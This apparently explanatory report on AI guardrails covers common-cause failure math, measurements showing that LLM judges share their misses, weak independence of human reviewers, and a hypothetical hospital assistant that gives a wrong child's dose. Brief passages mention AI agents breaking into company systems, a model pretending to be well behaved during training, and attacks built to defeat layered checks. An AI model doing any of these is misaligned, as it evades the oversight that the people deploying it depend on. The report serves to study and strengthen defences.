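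Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. By that measure, they judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, but substantial risk in producing intimate images of people without their consent. The first judgement now looks outdated, since AI agents have broken into real companies' computers. A developer that later raises its estimate of the added risk can't withdraw weights it has already published.

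These arguments suggest acting as soon as someone can tell harmful use from harmless use, while mistakes can still be corrected. That leaves plenty of time to deal with wrong advice at a hospital, but none to deal with hacking skill in an open-weight model. The developer can't remove the skill without making the model less useful for programming, and can't tell honest users from criminals once the weights are public, so it can only decide whether to publish them.

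### How much protection several layers give

Since no phase can address every risk, developers and integrators use defence in depth, combining guardrails in layers so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues include as layers safeguards in training, in the product and in monitoring after launch, as well as society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

If three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases and fail independently, only 0.1 percent get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

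Engineers who design safety equipment for industrial plants don't assume independence. Two pressure sensors may both fail because the same technician set them wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975 and is probably the most widely used way to allow for this. It splits each layer's failures into independent ones and ones with a cause that defeats every layer at once. If p is the miss rate of each layer, n is the number of layers and β is the share of misses with a common cause, then:

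joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If three layers each miss 10 percent of cases, and a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 percent. That is more than ten times the 0.1 percent that independent layers would let through.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Harm that gets past three layers | Harm that gets past four layers |
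|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If the layers fail independently, adding a fourth cuts the harm by 90 percent. But if a tenth of misses have a common cause, a fourth layer makes almost no difference, and the money would be better spent on making the existing layers less alike. Halving that share, β, to 5 percent would lower the rate for three layers to about 0.6 percent.

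IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, provides a checklist for estimating β, with 37 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. For sensors and the devices that act on their signals, β comes out between 1 and 10 percent. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. The range is still a useful comparison for AI guardrails, which can overlap far more.

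### Measurements of shared failure

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. The test included 560 actions that a guardrail should block. One guardrail was a set of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Guardrails | Dangerous actions missed by all | Expected if independent |
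|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.5% | |
| Two judges | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Three judges from one company | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| One judge and the fixed rules | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The judge in the first row missed 59 actions. The fixed rules caught 52 of those, while a second judge caught 30. A third judge caught only 3 of the 29 that the first two missed. Fitting the beta-factor formula to the two judges gives a β of about 46 percent.

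Choosing a judge from another company hardly helped. This agrees with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap was greater among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design, so better judges may also share more mistakes. Some of the overlap may arise because some actions are hard for any judge to assess, but Yang could not determine how much.

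A guardrail's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to existing guardrails. When Yang added cloud-computing rules to the fixed rules, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional cases among those that a group of three judges had missed. The most useful test of a new guardrail is to run it on the cases that the existing ones miss.

Combining different methods doesn't guarantee good protection, however. The rules missed 53 percent of a separate set of actions, which mostly involved cloud systems and other areas that the original rules didn't cover. Any overlap between the rules and the judges was too small for Yang to detect, but that doesn't prove they are independent. Nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the guardrails, and Bengio and colleagues warn that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can get through several.

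Guardrails from the same phase may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven methods of making models behave well against seven conditions that could defeat them. Training on human ratings and training on ratings by another AI had nearly all the same weaknesses. Both could fail, for example, if a model learned early on to pretend to be well behaved. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model's good behaviour in training didn't carry over safely to new situations. The comparison rests on reasoning and published work, not new experiments, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't count two kinds of behaviour training as independent layers.

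Guardrails from different phases may flag different content because developers build them for different purposes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined 257,210 sentences that none of four training-data filters had flagged. Three guardrails designed for deployed products each marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences as unsafe, most often over intellectual property, privacy or politics. A developer therefore can't assume that a data filter has caught everything a product's guardrail would flag. The guardrails' verdicts may be wrong, so the result doesn't show how much harm they would prevent.

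### When a person is an independent layer

A human reviewer and a software filter can fail together, even though they seem quite different. Rausand and Lundteigen use the term "coupling factor" for anything that exposes several safeguards to the same cause of failure, such as shared staff, procedures, software or location. A reviewer and a filter have a coupling factor if both rely on the same document, or if the reviewer relies on the filter.

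Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most cases, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. These checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

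*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the second signature had become "performative at best". The nurses were short of time and often knew both the patient and the medicine. One said the dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit of signing without a real check is hard to break because the dose usually is still right.

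A second nurse who checks a dose independently works it out from the original order before looking at what the first nurse prepared. The same approach can make a reviewer more independent of an AI guardrail. The reviewer needs the original question and a source of evidence that the guardrail doesn't use, and should work without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Serious cases should also reach the reviewer even if the software that normally forwards them has failed.

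Separate evidence can make a large difference to human review. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A clinician who was in the room remembers the conversation, which probably helps. Omissions may be harder to find because the reviewer has to notice what isn't on the page.

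Hiding a classifier's decisions from human reviewers does not by itself ensure that they catch what it misses. In Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands, the testers never saw the classifier's decisions, yet they caught very few of the dangerous commands it missed.

A technical guardrail may also depend on a human reviewer when there isn't one. One of the judges in Yang's experiment referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of deciding. That judge's miss rate is 1.4 percent if a reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8 percent if nobody reviews them and they go ahead.

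### The hospital assistant from start to finish

Several organisations may contribute to one answer to a patient. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, most hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies used the message inbox of Epic, a supplier of medical record software. Many used OpenAI's GPT-4 with their own customisation. Staff had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

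Suppose the hypothetical assistant in earlier sections comes from a similar chain of organizations, in which a developer hosts the model, a specialist company adapts it, and the hospital builds it into a product.

| Phase | Who acts | What they do | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Developer | Removes personal data from the training text and teaches the model to rely on the documents it receives | Whether those documents suit the patient |
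| Internal testing | Developer | Tests the model in isolation, with an automatic stop | The hospital's calendar, which isn't connected yet |
| Release | Developer | Runs classifiers and states that it hasn't tested advice on doses | Testing advice on doses |
| Adaptation | Specialist company | Fine-tunes the model on adults' questions and repeats the safety tests | Keeping out questions about children |
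| Integration | Hospital | Restricts calendar access, checks doses against its leaflets and has a pharmacist approve advice | Questions that the leaflets don't cover |
| Use | Hospital | Samples answers and tracks what patients ask about | Faults in the model itself |

A mother signs in and asks how much ibuprofen she can give her six-year-old son. The sign-in is valid, and the input classifier finds nothing harmful in the question. The search program retrieves the hospital's only ibuprofen leaflet, which is for adults. The model follows the leaflet, as it was trained to do. The output check finds the same dose in the leaflet and passes the answer. A busy pharmacist sees that the answer matches the leaflet displayed beside it and approves the answer.

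All the software worked as intended, but the child's dose was still wrong. The model, the output check and the pharmacist's screen all used the same leaflet, so they failed for the same reason. If the hospital receives 2,000 questions a day and 2 percent concern children, about 40 questions a day are exposed to this fault, even if the guardrails work well for adults.

The fault resulted from three assumptions. The developer had stated that it hadn't tested doses, and assumed that anyone building a medical product would do so. The specialist company had written "adult patients" in its statement of purpose and assumed that the hospital would keep out questions about anyone else. The hospital knew that the company had repeated the safety tests and assumed that those tests covered all the hospital's patients. Each assumption was reasonable, but nobody had tested a question about a child.

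The five placement questions suggest that the hospital is the best party to fix this. It knows that parents use the service, controls the software, and can correct a mistake the same day. The assistant could ask who the medicine is for, and the software could send every question about a child to a pharmacist who works from a pediatric reference book. This takes few resources and gives the pharmacist separate evidence.

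As a backup, the developer can train the model to ask about age before it discusses any dose. The model would then also ask in other hospitals' products, but the developer can't know which of them have suitable leaflets. After fine-tuning the model, the specialist company should test whether it still asks about age first.

### Who is responsible between the parties

Similar gaps have opened in practice. In one case, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company left a test environment connected to the internet. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that it is often unclear who is accountable for a guardrail. Guides to good practice solve part of the problem. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) draws on more than 1,200 sources to set out the steps an organisation should take when it adopts AI, when to take them and which teams are likely to be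 involved. This helps a hospital divide work between its IT staff and its managers, but it can't settle what the hospital may expect from an outside developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that a safe model is enough has lasted partly because it would make accountability simple: a company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantee failed. They write that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once context matters. As a start, they suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model, whether its weights are open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

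The principle of the least-cost avoider places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. That is usually the developer for personal details in the training data, and the hospital for the child's dose. The principle works only if that party knows about the risk, so whoever holds the information has to pass it on. If the developer had not disclosed its lack of dose testing, the hospital would have had to guess whether any had been done.

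Contracts can assign responsibility for some risks before any law does. When one party passes a model to another, the two could agree on a list of risks, with one owner for each, the evidence so far and what nobody has tested. The entry for children's doses might name the hospital's chief pharmacist as owner, cite 200 graded answers and note that no test covered babies. The recipient would accept each entry or send it back, and the model could not launch while any risk lacked an owner.

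The hospital also has to report problems back to the specialist company and the developer. If the pharmacist finds that the model ignores a patient's age, both companies need to know, because other hospitals may be using the same model. The agreement should therefore name a contact at each company and set a deadline for a reply.
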